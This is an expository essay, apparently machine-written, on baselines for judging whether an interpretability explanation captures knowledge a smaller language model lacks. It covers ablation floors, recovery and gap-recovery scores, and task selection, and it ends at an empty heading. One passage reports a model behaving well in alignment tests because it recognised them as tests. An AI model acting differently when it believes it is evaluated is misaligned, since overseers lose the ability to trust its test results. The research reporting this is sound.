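# Baselines for judging whether an explanation adds knowledge beyond a smaller model

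## What it means for an explanation to add knowledge

In the study of neural networks, an explanation is a human-readable account of how a network produces its behaviour. It may be a paragraph of text, a short program, a set of labelled features, or a labelled circuit, which is a diagram of the parts of a network that together carry out some computation. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that looks for the mechanisms inside networks, often judge an explanation of a large language model by measuring how much of the model's performance remains when the explanation replaces part of it. But a much smaller model can reach most of that performance without any explanation, so a high score may reflect only what the smaller model could already do. An explanation adds knowledge beyond a smaller model when it contains something the smaller model lacks.

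### Language models and their parts

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Its next-token loss, or cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next, averaged over many positions, so lower is better. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A model that always assigned the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 nats, and one that always assigned it a probability of one twentieth would have a loss of about 3.0. Good scores on this measure do not require much intelligence. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review of the field, cites a finding that a model 1% the size of GPT-3 predicts next tokens better than humans do.

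The network turns input text into output probabilities by computing long lists of intermediate numbers, called activations, layer by layer. To learn what a part of the network contributes, a researcher can ablate it, which means removing it or overwriting its activations with an uninformative value, and measure how much the loss rises. Zero ablation replaces the activations with zeros. Mean ablation replaces them with their average over many inputs, which keeps the network closer to its normal states. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses mean ablation for this reason, since zeros can destabilise a modern network and exaggerate the importance of whatever they replaced. Researchers often use the ablated model's loss as the floor of a test, the performance that counts as zero.

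Because raw activations are hard to read, many researchers train a second, simpler network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite them. Its encoder turns an activation vector into a few active features from a very large dictionary, and its decoder rebuilds the original vector from those features. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained one with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations. Their design keeps a fixed number of the strongest features and sets the rest to zero. Each feature is only a direction with a number attached until someone reads the texts that activate it and writes a label.

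### Three ways to score an explanation

To score an explanation, a tester has to use it for a task. In a replacement test, the explanation takes the place of part of the model, and the tester measures the performance that remains. Gao and colleagues, for example, replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with their autoencoder's reconstruction and recorded the loss. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes the usual procedure. The model runs over the same 1,000 passages three times, once unchanged, once with the layer's activations set to zero, and once with the reconstruction in their place. The score is the third loss's position on the scale set by the first two. This test scores the reconstruction, which uses the exact strength of every active feature but not the human-readable labels. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of benchmarks for sparse autoencoders, treats a good trade-off between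 sparsity and this kind of fidelity as necessary but not sufficient.

An augmentation test gives the explanation to a smaller model and measures how much closer its performance gets to the large model's. For example, a tester might give a small model a written account of how a large one solves a family of programming problems, then count how many more of them the small model solves with the account than without it.

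A prediction test uses the explanation to predict what the large model will do on new inputs. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) asked models questions such as whether a described patient has heart disease. A second model then predicted the first model's answer for a slightly different patient, with and without the first model's own explanation. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions, the explanations closed 11% to 37% of the gap between prediction without them and perfect prediction.

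Augmentation and prediction tests both need a reader, a model or person that uses the explanation to answer questions. The reader's own knowledge complicates the scoring.

### Why a high score can mean little

In December 2023, four people argued over these scores in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a written dialogue on the forum LessWrong. Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, were sceptical of the field. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, was more hopeful, and Oliver Habryka of LessWrong moderated.

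Shlegeris objected to using mean ablation as the floor when measuring how much loss an explanation recovers. He argued that if a researcher replaces part of a model with code that implements the explanation, the share of loss recovered will be very high even if the code captures nothing of what makes the model smart. GPT-2 small, a weak model from 2019, already closes most of the gap in loss between a mean-ablated model and GPT-4. An explanation could therefore do as well as GPT-2 small and still leave out everything GPT-4 can do that GPT-2 small cannot.

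*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports losses for Pythia, a family of open language models in several sizes. On one set of validation text, Pythia-6.9B has a loss of 2.967 nats, and splicing in a sparse autoencoder raises it by 0.238 to 3.205. Pythia-1.4B, about a fifth of the size, has a loss of 3.190 on its own. If ablation raised the larger model's loss to 10 nats, a round number chosen for illustration, the spliced model and Pythia-1.4B would both score 97% on a scale from the ablated model (0%) to the intact one (100%). The autoencoder may still have captured things that Pythia-1.4B lacks while damaging others that both models have. Greenblatt made this point about explanations of GPT-4, saying that a researcher might well understand something specific to the larger model but that this kind of score cannot show it.

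Nanda conceded much of this. Knowledge of basic syntax accounts for a great deal of the loss, he said, and mean ablation may destroy it. He countered that the difference between GPT-2 small and GPT-4 could be very large on specific, narrow prompts, and asked about measuring the share of the difference between those two models that an explanation accounts for. Shlegeris answered that this only rescales the old measure, so that the question remains how high the number has to be. He is right about the arithmetic. Still, the rescaled number is easier to read, because zero now marks what the smaller model does unaided. (Greenblatt wanted about 99% on the old scale, which Nanda disputed.)

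### The 80% proposal

Later in the dialogue, Shlegeris suggested a project for the junior researchers Nanda supervises. They would pick tasks on which a bigger model is vastly better than a smaller one, derive an explanation from the bigger model, and give it to the smaller one to try to bring its performance 80% of the way to the bigger model's. Shlegeris said that if Nanda hoped that 80% could mean capturing more of the relevant knowledge than a small model has, he should perhaps work towards that directly.

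Nanda restated the idea as a search for a circuit in the large model. On a task small models cannot do, such as hard questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, the circuit should preserve 80% of the large model's lead when everything outside it is overwritten with activations from other inputs. Shlegeris accepted the restatement, though it describes a different experiment. His own version is an augmentation test, where the small model does the task with help, whereas Nanda's is a replacement test, where the large model does the task with most of its parts disabled and the smaller model serves as the floor. Nanda's version could succeed without anyone understanding the circuit, since the circuit still runs on the large model's own weights. Shlegeris made this point himself a little later, saying that even if only a few components matter, someone still has to show that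 the explanation describes what they do. Nanda agreed that a circuit's parts and connections need meanings before it counts as an explanation.

Nobody in the exchange was confident that the project would work. Greenblatt thought it far harder than anything the field had done, and gave the example of learning how a two-billion-parameter model writes code. Shlegeris also expected it to fail, but he wanted Nanda to try because one of Nanda's favourite arguments for the field depended on the outcome. Nanda pointed out that a large enough circuit will always preserve 80%, so the experiment would test whether a small one can. He had some hope for multiple-choice questions, where performance jumps between small and large models, but he expected factual knowledge to be spread over many layers. Narrowing the test to a single pair of prompts would add other noise, such as a model's preference for John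 over Mary because John is the more common name.

Greenblatt returned to the idea in a comment replying to the interpretability researcher Arthur Conmy. He wrote that if GPT-3.5 does half as well as GPT-4 on some task, explaining 80% of GPT-4's performance would be enough to show something interesting that GPT-3.5 does not have. He expected this to be much harder than recovering 80% of the loss on web text, because success at a task such as programming is more sensitive to small errors. Greenblatt's 80% is a share of GPT-4's whole performance, whereas Nanda's was a share of the gap between the models. In Greenblatt's example, explaining 80% of GPT-4's performance amounts to explaining 60% of the gap.

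### True, useful and additional

Disputes about explanations often conflate three claims: that the explanation is true of the large model, that it is useful, and that it contains something the smaller model lacks.

An explanation is true if the large model works as it describes. Researchers mostly call this faithfulness, and the 2025 review *Unboxing the Black Box* lists the lack of accepted metrics for it among the field's open challenges. False explanations can score well. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that activates at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but an older automatic method gives a high score to the explanation that it activates on every "stop". False explanations can also sound reasonable. In one of the moral dilemmas that Mayne and colleagues used, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men rather than swerve into four women, citing a principle of not taking active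 measures, but it swerved when the sexes were swapped.

An explanation may be true and still add no knowledge beyond a smaller model. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argues that most neurons in modern language models are legible, and estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles (a neuron's positive and negative sides, counted separately) in the model Qwen3-32B have one main job. This estimate concerns legibility, not added knowledge. Cammarata also trained versions of an image model across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that a small network may have one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger one has separate neurons for specific cars. The label "car" would be true of both, but it leaves out the finer distinctions that the larger network adds. Nanda has a different worry, reported in Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, that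 making sense of some of what a neuron does doesn't guarantee a complete picture.

Whether an explanation is useful depends on the purpose. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* defines understanding as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour or reach other practical goals. Very partial knowledge can be enough. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which sets out the later position of Nanda's team, describes Anthropic researchers' work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which behaved well in alignment tests partly because it recognised them as tests. The researchers subtracted a single direction, derived from one contrasting pair of prompts, from the model's activations, and misaligned behaviour reappeared at a rate of about 8%. Nanda's team now wants to judge interpretability by such practical results on tasks and not by approximation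 error. For a purpose like this, it does not matter whether a smaller model has the same direction. But a claim that a method is useful does require showing that it outperforms an alternative. When Habryka suggested watching for deception-related neurons in a model under test, Greenblatt replied that a probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations, would probably work better.

Whether an explanation adds knowledge always depends on what it is compared with. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (2025) compares AlphaZero, a system that learned chess by playing itself, with human chess. The researchers extracted concepts from AlphaZero and kept those that they could teach to another AI agent and that contained information absent from human games. In *Where Larger Models Excel*, Lin and Huang (2026) compare a larger model with a smaller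 one from the same family. They selected questions that the larger model answers far more reliably and had a third model describe in plain language what the larger one did better. Those descriptions are natural candidates for additional knowledge, and an augmentation test could show whether they help the smaller model.

An explanation can pass that test and still be false. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* mentions a small transformer that learned to do modular addition (addition with wrap-around, as on a clock face) using a strategy based on Fourier transforms. If someone explained that the network adds the numbers and takes the remainder, a reader who could not do the task before would be able to get every answer right, even though the explanation would misdescribe how the network gets them.

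### The order of work

To test whether an explanation adds knowledge, the tester first chooses a task on which the large model has a clear lead, because otherwise there is no gap for the explanation to fill. The tester then fixes the score and its floor and, if a difference in loss is hard to judge, converts it into the training compute that would have produced the same improvement. Next, the tester chooses a smaller model matched to the tested condition in data, compute, inputs and effort, gives it the explanation, and measures how much its score rises. The tester then checks whether the reader supplied some of the knowledge, and whether a shuffled, empty or mismatched explanation would have produced the same gains. After these checks, the tester can assess how much of the gap the explanation closed.

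## Choosing a task on which the large model is ahead

In the 2023 dialogue on interpretability, Greenblatt's example of a suitable task was the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark with several levels of difficulty. He put GPT-4 at 50% and GPT-3.5 at 20% on these problems, and said that an explanation reaching 40% would be impressive. Such an explanation would cover 20 of the 30 points between the two models. Both models are now old, but the same calculation works for any pair with a clear gap.

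GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 perform almost equally well on web text. Greenblatt estimated that GPT-3.5 achieves about 98% of GPT-4's improvement over simple word-frequency predictions, though he said he should double-check the numbers. An explanation would have to exceed that 98% for its score to show anything that GPT-3.5 lacks. On APPS, GPT-3.5 gets only 40% of GPT-4's score.

Greenblatt expected 40% on APPS to be hard to reach for basically the same reason as 98% on web text, since both involve many different abilities. The advantage of the coding task is that a tester could recognise a success.

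### Broad text or a narrow task

A large model has little room to outperform a smaller one on web text because most of the tokens are easy to predict. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) recorded the loss of several Pythia models on each of about 10 million tokens. The models had from 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, not counting embeddings. Losses near zero were by far the most common, and larger models had more of them. Predicting many of these tokens requires only the syntax and common facts that ablation destroys and a weak explanation can restore.

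Easy tokens add almost nothing to an intact model's average loss. Michaud and colleagues found that the average comes mostly from tokens with losses of 5 to 10 bits, where the model gave the right token a probability between 1 in 32 and 1 in 1,024. No model can predict some of these tokens. *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (2026) compares two models that differ in the scale of their starting weights, and sorts tokens into ten groups by difficulty. The better model's advantage peaked on moderately to highly difficult tokens. The hardest tokens were mostly noisy fragments and rare symbols that neither model could predict. The comparison was not between models of different sizes, but if the same pattern holds for those, an average over web text mixes the tokens on which the larger model is ahead with many easy ones and a good deal of noise.

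A narrow task removes much of this, but it also narrows the conclusion. If an explanation closes the gap on interview-level programming, that isn't evidence that it would do the same on translation or chess. A narrow task is still the better choice for most testers, because a high score on broad text reveals so little.

### Scoring only the tokens where the models differ

A tester who wants to keep ordinary text can instead score only the tokens on which the large model does better. In *R2R*, Fu, Ge and colleagues (2025) developed a way to find such tokens, though their aim was to have a small model write most of an answer, using a large one only where necessary. They used two reasoning models from DeepSeek's R1 family, with 32 billion and 1.5 billion parameters.

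The larger model answered 2,094 questions, producing 7.6 million tokens. At each position, the smaller model read the answer so far and predicted the next token. Its prediction differed from the larger model's token 10.8% of the time. Many of these differences were trivial, such as "let us" for "let's", so the researchers had the larger model finish the sentence from each of the two tokens and asked another model whether the results differed in meaning or logic. They did at 4.9% of all positions (2.8% in mathematics, 4.7% in code and 9.7% in question answering).

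These few tokens matter a great deal. On AIME, a mathematics competition, the larger model is 4.8 times as accurate as the smaller one. Fu and colleagues took 17 AIME problems that the larger model had solved, had the smaller model write the answers, and used the larger one only at tokens that changed the reasoning, about 3% of the total. Together the models solved 16 of the problems. The sample is small, but the result fits Nanda's remark in the dialogue that most of what matters in the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 comes from a few crucial places where one is right and the other wrong.

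Filtering tokens by the smaller model's uncertainty takes less compute. This uncertainty can be measured as entropy, which is higher when a model spreads its probability more widely. The smaller model's entropy was 3.8 times as high at the tokens that changed the reasoning as at the rest. Uncertainty alone would also select tokens that no model can predict, so the tester still has to check that the large model does well on the selected tokens.

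A tester who keeps only the tokens on which the large model wins will find a gap even if the two models are equally good, because each will beat the other on some tokens by luck. To avoid this, the tester can use one set of texts to learn which kinds of token show a gap, then score every token of those kinds in a fresh set.

### The quantization account of scaling

Michaud and colleagues offer a theory of why the gap might be concentrated in particular tokens. They suppose that a model's knowledge consists of discrete pieces, called quanta, that a model either has or lacks. A quantum might be a fact, a small algorithm or a basic skill. Models learn the most frequently useful quanta first, and a larger model has room for more of them.

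In the simplest version, each token depends on a single quantum. The model's loss on that token is *b* before it learns the quantum and a lower value *a* afterwards. The theory also assumes that the *k*-th most useful quantum is needed with a frequency proportional to *k* to the power −(α + 1), where α is a positive constant. Summing over the quanta that a model has not yet learned shows that its average loss exceeds *a* by an amount proportional to *n* to the power −α, where *n* is the number it has learned. If every quantum uses the same number of parameters, *n* is proportional to the model's size. The average loss then falls smoothly as the model grows, although the loss on each token drops in a single step.

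For the Pythia models, Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of about 0.083. Under the theory's assumptions, a model ten times as large has learned ten times as many quanta, but its excess loss is only about 17% lower because the new quanta are rarely needed. An explanation could omit nine-tenths of what the large model has learned and still score well on average loss.

The evidence for the theory is mixed. On an artificial problem with 500 subtasks of varying frequency, small networks improved abruptly on each subtask and smoothly on average, as predicted. In real text, the loss on some tokens dropped at one particular model size, but on most tokens it improved at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that these tokens depend on many quanta at once. They also concede that a smooth process might be the simpler account, that some of the sharp drops could be noise, and that discreteness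 is probably their riskiest assumption. Nanda cited their paper from memory for the claim that larger models differ mainly in having more tokens at near-zero loss. The paper does report more such tokens, but it also finds that most tokens improve gradually, which counts against a clean division between tokens a model has mastered and tokens it has not.

If the quantization account is right, a good task depends on a few quanta that the large model has learned and the smaller one has not. If most tokens depend on many quanta, even a correct explanation of one mechanism will close only part of the gap between the models. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, a 2026 paper that builds on the theory, treats model size and the amount of unique training text as jointly limiting how many quanta a model can learn. A gap between two models may therefore come from their data as well as their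 size.

### Accuracy, loss or agreement

The choice of metric can change how large a gap looks. The best-known example is emergent abilities, which small models lack and which seem to appear suddenly as models grow. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that the suddenness often comes from all-or-nothing scoring. If a model gets each token of an *L*-token answer right with independent probability *p*, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p* to the power *L*.

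Suppose an answer has ten tokens, and the smaller model gets each one right 80% of the time and the large model 95%. Their accuracies on whole answers are 11% and 60%, so a gap of 15 points per token becomes a gap of 49 points per answer. If an explanation brings the smaller model to 90% per token, it closes two-thirds of the per-token gap. But accuracy on whole answers rises only to 35%, which closes about half of the whole-answer gap. The tester has to choose between per-token and whole-answer accuracy before seeing the results.

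Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities others had identified in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, appeared under two all-or-nothing metrics, exact string match and multiple-choice grade. When they rescored GPT-3 models' arithmetic by the number of wrong tokens, the sudden jumps in accuracy became smooth improvements. They also showed that small test sets can hide a weak ability. A model that is right 1% of the time has a 37% chance of scoring zero on 100 questions.

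Other work limits this conclusion. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that MMLU performance still turns upwards at a certain pretraining loss when scored by the probability of the correct choice. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), which Schaeffer and colleagues were answering, had already found three BIG-Bench tasks with jumps under every available metric, including some that give partial credit. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) names modular arithmetic among the tasks where changing the metric does not remove the jump. A smooth metric can also measure the wrong thing. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) finds that on a word-unscrambling task, the number of wrong tokens correlates poorly with exact match, which is probably what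 people care about.

A sudden gap may be real, but the knowledge behind it can be trivial. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) reset the last attention layer and the output layer of two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, then trained each further on news text and MMLU questions, using 80 random seeds. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the training data, the smaller model's runs split into two groups. One scored near 0% because it had not learned to answer in the multiple-choice format, and the other scored at least 25%, the level of guessing. The larger model's runs were consistently around or above 25%. The split also appeared in the smaller model's loss, so all-or-nothing scoring had not created it. A tester who used one of the near-zero runs would find a gap of 25 points or more, and might close most of it by telling the smaller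 model to answer with a letter. Testers can reduce this risk by trying several smaller models, or several training runs of one, and giving each the answer format.

Agreement with the large model is a third kind of score. It measures whether an explanation reproduces what the large model does, including its mistakes. Accuracy doesn't measure this, because an explanation that solves 40% of APPS problems might solve many that GPT-4 fails and miss many that GPT-4 solves. But agreement also has a high baseline. In the experiment by Fu and colleagues, the 1.5-billion-parameter model already agreed with the larger one on 89% of tokens. Some agreement also comes from errors that both models make, such as falling for the same misleading wording, and an explanation earns no credit for reproducing those. The most informative items are those on which the two models give different answers, including those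 the large model gets wrong.

Accuracy is the natural main score when the claim is that an explanation gives a smaller model an ability, and agreement with the large model is the natural one when the claim is that the explanation describes the large model. Loss is a useful addition to either score because it shows small changes that right-or-wrong scoring misses.

### Mechanisms that small models share

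A gap in performance is easier to interpret if the large model uses a mechanism that the smaller one lacks. The standard tasks of circuit research do poorly here. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, studied four of them in the Pythia models:

- In indirect object identification, the model reads "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary" (70 examples).
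- In the gendered-pronoun task, it should refer back to a named person with the expected pronoun (70 examples).
- In the greater-than task, it reads that a war lasted from 1732 to 17-something and should give a later year (200 examples).
- In subject-verb agreement, it should continue "The keys on the cabinet" with "are" and not "is" (200 examples).

The researchers searched for circuits in models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at checkpoints spread over 300 billion tokens of training. For each circuit, they looked for the smallest set of connections that kept at least 80% of the model's performance when they corrupted everything else. They then worked out how the 160-million-parameter model identifies indirect objects, and measured how far the larger models depend on the same steps. The scores were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the attention heads that do the last step,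 copying the right name or suppressing the wrong one. Unlike the 160-million-parameter model's circuit, the larger models' circuits included heads that detect repeated tokens, and larger models tended to have larger circuits.

All but the smallest model tended to reach the same performance by the end of training. A circuit that keeps only 80% of the 2.8-billion-parameter model's performance may therefore do worse than the whole 160-million-parameter model. Such a circuit can be a correct account of the larger model, but on these tasks the larger model has no lead over the smaller one for the circuit to recover. The larger model does have a lead over the 70-million-parameter model, which never learned to identify indirect objects, but almost any other small model would match the larger one on that task. Tigges and colleagues chose the tasks because small models can do them, and they warn that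 harder tasks may show more variety.

### Planning as a candidate

One participant in the 2023 dialogue suggested studying planning, which seemed likely in GPT-4 but much less clear in smaller models. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, looked for it in Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They define latent planning as having an internal representation of a later word that both causes the model to produce that word and shapes the words leading up to it. In their main task, a model completes sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". To choose "an" over "a", the model must already have selected "accountant".

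The task has 458 items, of which 105 require "an". Hanna and Ameisen scored the "a" and "an" items separately. The models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters always chose "a", performance improved steadily through the middle sizes, and the 14-billion-parameter model got more than 80% of the "an" items right. Overall accuracy would have hidden most of this, since a model that always answers "a" scores 77%.

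They also checked whether the small models failed because they lacked simpler knowledge. In a companion task with 360 items, the models had to choose "is" or "are" before stating how many animals were left. Small models chose the wrong verb but still gave the right number, producing phrases like "there are 1 dog". They could do the subtraction but did not use the result early enough to pick the verb.

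To find the mechanism, the researchers used transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict a layer's output from its input. They found features for the planned word, such as "accountant". Setting these features to zero made the correct article less likely on "an" items, and multiplying them by five made it more likely on items the model had failed. Amplifying random features did not help. The intervention also worked in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, which have weaker versions of the mechanism. The 1.7-billion-parameter model is therefore a better baseline than the 8-billion-parameter model for an explanation of how the 14-billion-parameter model plans its articles, because the 8-billion-parameter model already has part of the mechanism.

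The result does not extend to planning in general. On rhyming couplets, Hanna and Ameisen found that the larger models chose a rhyme in advance, but even they did little to build the line towards it. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), however, in *What's the plan?*, found signs of planning in all 23 open models they tested, which had 1 to 32 billion parameters, though the signs were weaker in small models. They averaged a model's activations over first lines ending in one rhyme, subtracted the average for another rhyme, and added the difference to its activations at the end of a new first line. This changed the rhyme the model produced. They then deleted the first line and the last word of the second line, and had the model fill in the missing word. It chose a word with the intended rhyme more often than chance, so the rest of the line must have been leading up to that rhyme.

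Differences in method could explain some of the disagreement. Hanna and Ameisen say their rule for finding rhyme features misses many of them, so their intervention may have been too weak. Whichever result holds up, a tester has to measure whether the small model plans on the chosen task rather than assume it doesn't. The "an" items pass that check for the Qwen-3 models.

### How many questions the test needs

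Noise can be larger than a small gap between two models' scores. If the models answer separate sets of *n* questions and get shares *p* and *q* right, the standard error of the difference is the square root of [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] / *n*. The 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed difference.

If the large model scores 50% and the smaller model 20% on 100 questions each, the 30-point gap has a standard error of 6.4 points and a 95% interval of about 17 to 43 points, so the large model is clearly ahead. If the scores are 50% and 45%, the five-point gap has a standard error of 7.1 points and an interval of about −9 to 19, so the smaller model might well be the better one. Excluding zero from that interval would take about 765 questions per model, and an 80% chance of detecting a true five-point gap would take about twice as many.

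Measuring how much of a gap an explanation closes takes even more questions. If the gap is 30 points, telling a half-closed gap from a fully closed one means detecting a 15-point difference, which requires about 80 questions by the same standard. If the gap is five points, the difference is 2.5 points, which requires about 3,070 questions.

Giving both models the same questions helps, because only questions that exactly one model gets right affect the comparison. If the large model alone is right on 7.5% of questions and the smaller model alone on 2.5%, about 150 questions are enough for the confidence interval around the five-point gap to exclude zero. Even so, finding a task with a wider gap is usually easier than writing thousands of questions.

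### When to reject a task

A tester should look for another task if any of these is true:

- The smaller model's score is within the margin of error of the large model's, or there are too few questions to tell a half-closed gap from a closed one.
- The large model does badly too, so that most of the remaining errors are on items neither model can get right.
- A fixed answer, such as always choosing the commoner option, earns most of the points.
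- The gap disappears when the smaller model sees the answer format, or when the tester tries another training run or another model of the same size.
- The gap appears under only one metric, and the tester has no independent reason to prefer that metric.
- The smaller model already uses the mechanism that the explanation describes.
- A reader could answer from the input text alone, without the explanation.

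## Scoring recovery against a smaller model

Once a task has a clear gap, the tester needs a number for how much of that gap an explanation closes. The usual number is the recovery score *R*. It measures how far the explanation brings the loss from a floor, such as the loss of an ablated model, towards the loss of the large model:

*R* = (floor loss − explanation loss) / (floor loss − large-model loss)

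The explanation loss is the loss the tester measures with the explanation in use. *R* is 0% if the explanation does no better than the floor and 100% if it matches the large model. The tester can compute the same score, *s*, from the smaller model's loss on the task. *s* is the share of the distance from the floor to the large model that the smaller model covers without an explanation.

Gap recovery, *G*, uses the smaller model as the floor:

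*G* = (smaller-model loss − explanation loss) / (smaller-model loss − large-model loss)

A tester who has only *R* and *s* can still work out *G*. Let *D* be the distance from the original floor to the large model. The explanation loss is then the floor loss minus *RD*, the smaller-model loss is the floor loss minus *sD*, and the large-model loss is the floor loss minus *D*. Putting these into the formula for *G* gives (*R* − *s*)*D* on top and (1 − *s*)*D* underneath, and *D* cancels:

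*G* = (*R* − *s*) / (1 − *s*)

In an invented example, the floor is 7.0 nats, the smaller model's loss is 3.2 and the large model's is 2.7, so *D* is 4.3 and *s* is 3.8 / 4.3, or 88%. An explanation with a loss of 3.1 has an *R* of 91% and a *G* of 20%. Another with a loss of 3.4 still has an *R* of 84%, but its *G* is −40% because the smaller model alone has a lower loss.

### What a change of floor does

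The formula confirms Shlegeris's remark in the 2023 dialogue that changing the floor only rescales the score. For a given task and pair of models, *G* increases linearly with *R*, so the two scores always rank explanations in the same order. The table applies several floors to the invented example, in which explanation A has a loss of 3.1 and explanation B has a loss of 3.4.

| Floor | Floor loss | Smaller model | Explanation A | Explanation B |
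|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 12.0 | 95% | 96% | 92% |
| Mean ablation | 7.0 | 88% | 91% | 84% |
| Bigram frequencies | 5.5 | 82% | 86% | 75% |
| Smaller model | 3.2 | 0% | 20% | −40% |

Nothing about the explanations changes from row to row, but only in the last row can a reader see at a glance that B is worse than the smaller model. The last row also comes out the same whichever floor the tester started from, because the original floor has dropped out of the formula. (In a circuit test the type of ablation still matters, since it determines what fills the parts of the model outside the circuit and so affects the explanation loss itself.)

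The rescaling also magnifies differences near the top of the scale. One point of *R* corresponds to 1 / (1 − *s*) points of *G*, which is 8.6 in this example. With Greenblatt's estimate of 98% for GPT-3.5 on web text, one point of *R* corresponds to 50 points of *G*. The 99% he wanted from an explanation is therefore a *G* of 50%, and an explanation with an *R* of 90% has a *G* of −400%. The target is easier to argue about when stated as half of GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5 than as 99% recovery, most of which GPT-3.5 already achieves.

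Measurement error grows by the same factor. An error of half a point in *R* becomes about 4 points of *G* in the invented example and 25 points in Greenblatt's.

The rescaling can change how explanations of different tasks rank against each other. If two explanations both have an *R* of 90%, but the smaller model's *s* is 60% on one task and 88% on the other, their gap recoveries are 75% and 17%. Averaging *R* over several tasks hides this difference.

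### Zero and mean ablation

*R* also equals 1 minus the ratio of the loss increase that remains with the explanation in use to the loss increase at the floor. A worse floor makes the denominator larger and so inflates *R*.

Zero ablation can produce very bad floors. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues introduced a sparse autoencoder that computes which features are active separately from how strongly, in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*. They scored it with *R* against zero ablation and also listed the losses behind the scores. One model they used was Gemma-7B, an open Google model with a loss of 2.543 nats on their text. The table gives its loss after they set one site in layer 20 to zero, and the loss at which an explanation of that site would have an *R* of 90%. Each layer has two sublayers, attention and the MLP (a feedforward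 network), and the residual stream is the running total that carries information between layers.

| Site set to zero | Loss after zeroing | Loss when *R* is 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Attention output | 2.573 | 2.546 |
| MLP output | 2.688 | 2.557 |
| Residual stream | 19.589 | 4.247 |

An *R* of 90% means almost no damage to the model in the first two rows but very heavy damage in the third. Gemma's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so a model that assigned them all equal probability would have a loss of about 12.5 nats. Gemma's loss is much higher than that when its residual stream is set to zero. If uniform guessing were the floor instead, the third row's loss of 4.247 would give an *R* of 83%.

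Rajamanoharan and colleagues call zero ablation arguably too poor a baseline and consider mean ablation better justified. One reason they give is that *R* against mean ablation tends towards zero as an autoencoder's number of active features falls towards zero. *R* against zero ablation instead tends towards some positive value, which gives undue credit to an autoencoder with almost no active features.

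Mean ablation also has problems, because the tester has to specify which texts the average comes from and the result may not be a lower bound on performance. At one attention site in Gemma's layer 27, mean ablation lowered the loss, and some autoencoders scored above 100%. Rajamanoharan and colleagues traced this to a mismatch between Gemma's original training data and the text they used for the autoencoders. When mean ablation gives a lower loss than the intact model, the denominator of *R* is negative and the score is meaningless. Rajamanoharan and colleagues suggest reporting the increase in loss instead, which avoids this problem and allows comparisons between sites.

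### Resample and optimal ablation

Resample ablation replaces a part's activations with those from another, randomly chosen input. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) argues for it over both zero and mean ablation. Calling a part unimportant usually means that its activations carry no relevant information about the current input, and resampling removes any such information while leaving the activations looking normal. Zeros and averages can push the network into states it never otherwise enters, and they remove the variation in a part's output, which the network may depend on.

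Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, object that resampling inserts false information as well as removing true information. Activations from another input may lead the rest of the network to treat one sentence as if it were another. They call this spoofing, and want to measure only deletion, the loss of true information. Their method, optimal ablation, replaces the part's activations with the single constant that gives the lowest average loss. They find this constant by gradient descent, starting from the mean activation.

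No other replacement that ignores the input can have a lower average loss than optimal ablation, which uses the best constant. Zero and mean ablation also use constants, so they cannot do better. Resampling draws a value at random, so its expected loss is an average of the losses from many constants, which cannot be lower than the lowest of them. Optimal ablation therefore always gives the lowest *R* of these floors.

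Li and Janson compared the methods in GPT-2 small on the task of identifying indirect objects. They ablated one attention head or MLP at a time and measured how far the model's output moved from its normal predictions. For the median component, the increase in loss under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the increase under zero ablation, 17.7% of that under resample ablation and 33.0% of that under mean ablation. For a component with the median ratio, an explanation with an *R* of 95% against zero ablation would have only 55% against optimal ablation. A 95% against resample ablation would become 72%, and a 95% against mean ablation would become 85%.

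The dispute is partly about what the floor should represent. Redwood Research wants to know whether the network currently uses the information in a part, while Li and Janson want to know how well the network could do without it. Li and Janson's floor is the more cautious choice when *R* is used to measure what an explanation restores, because it gives the explanation less credit for repairing damage that the ablation itself caused. But neither floor accounts for what a smaller model has learned.

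### Word frequencies

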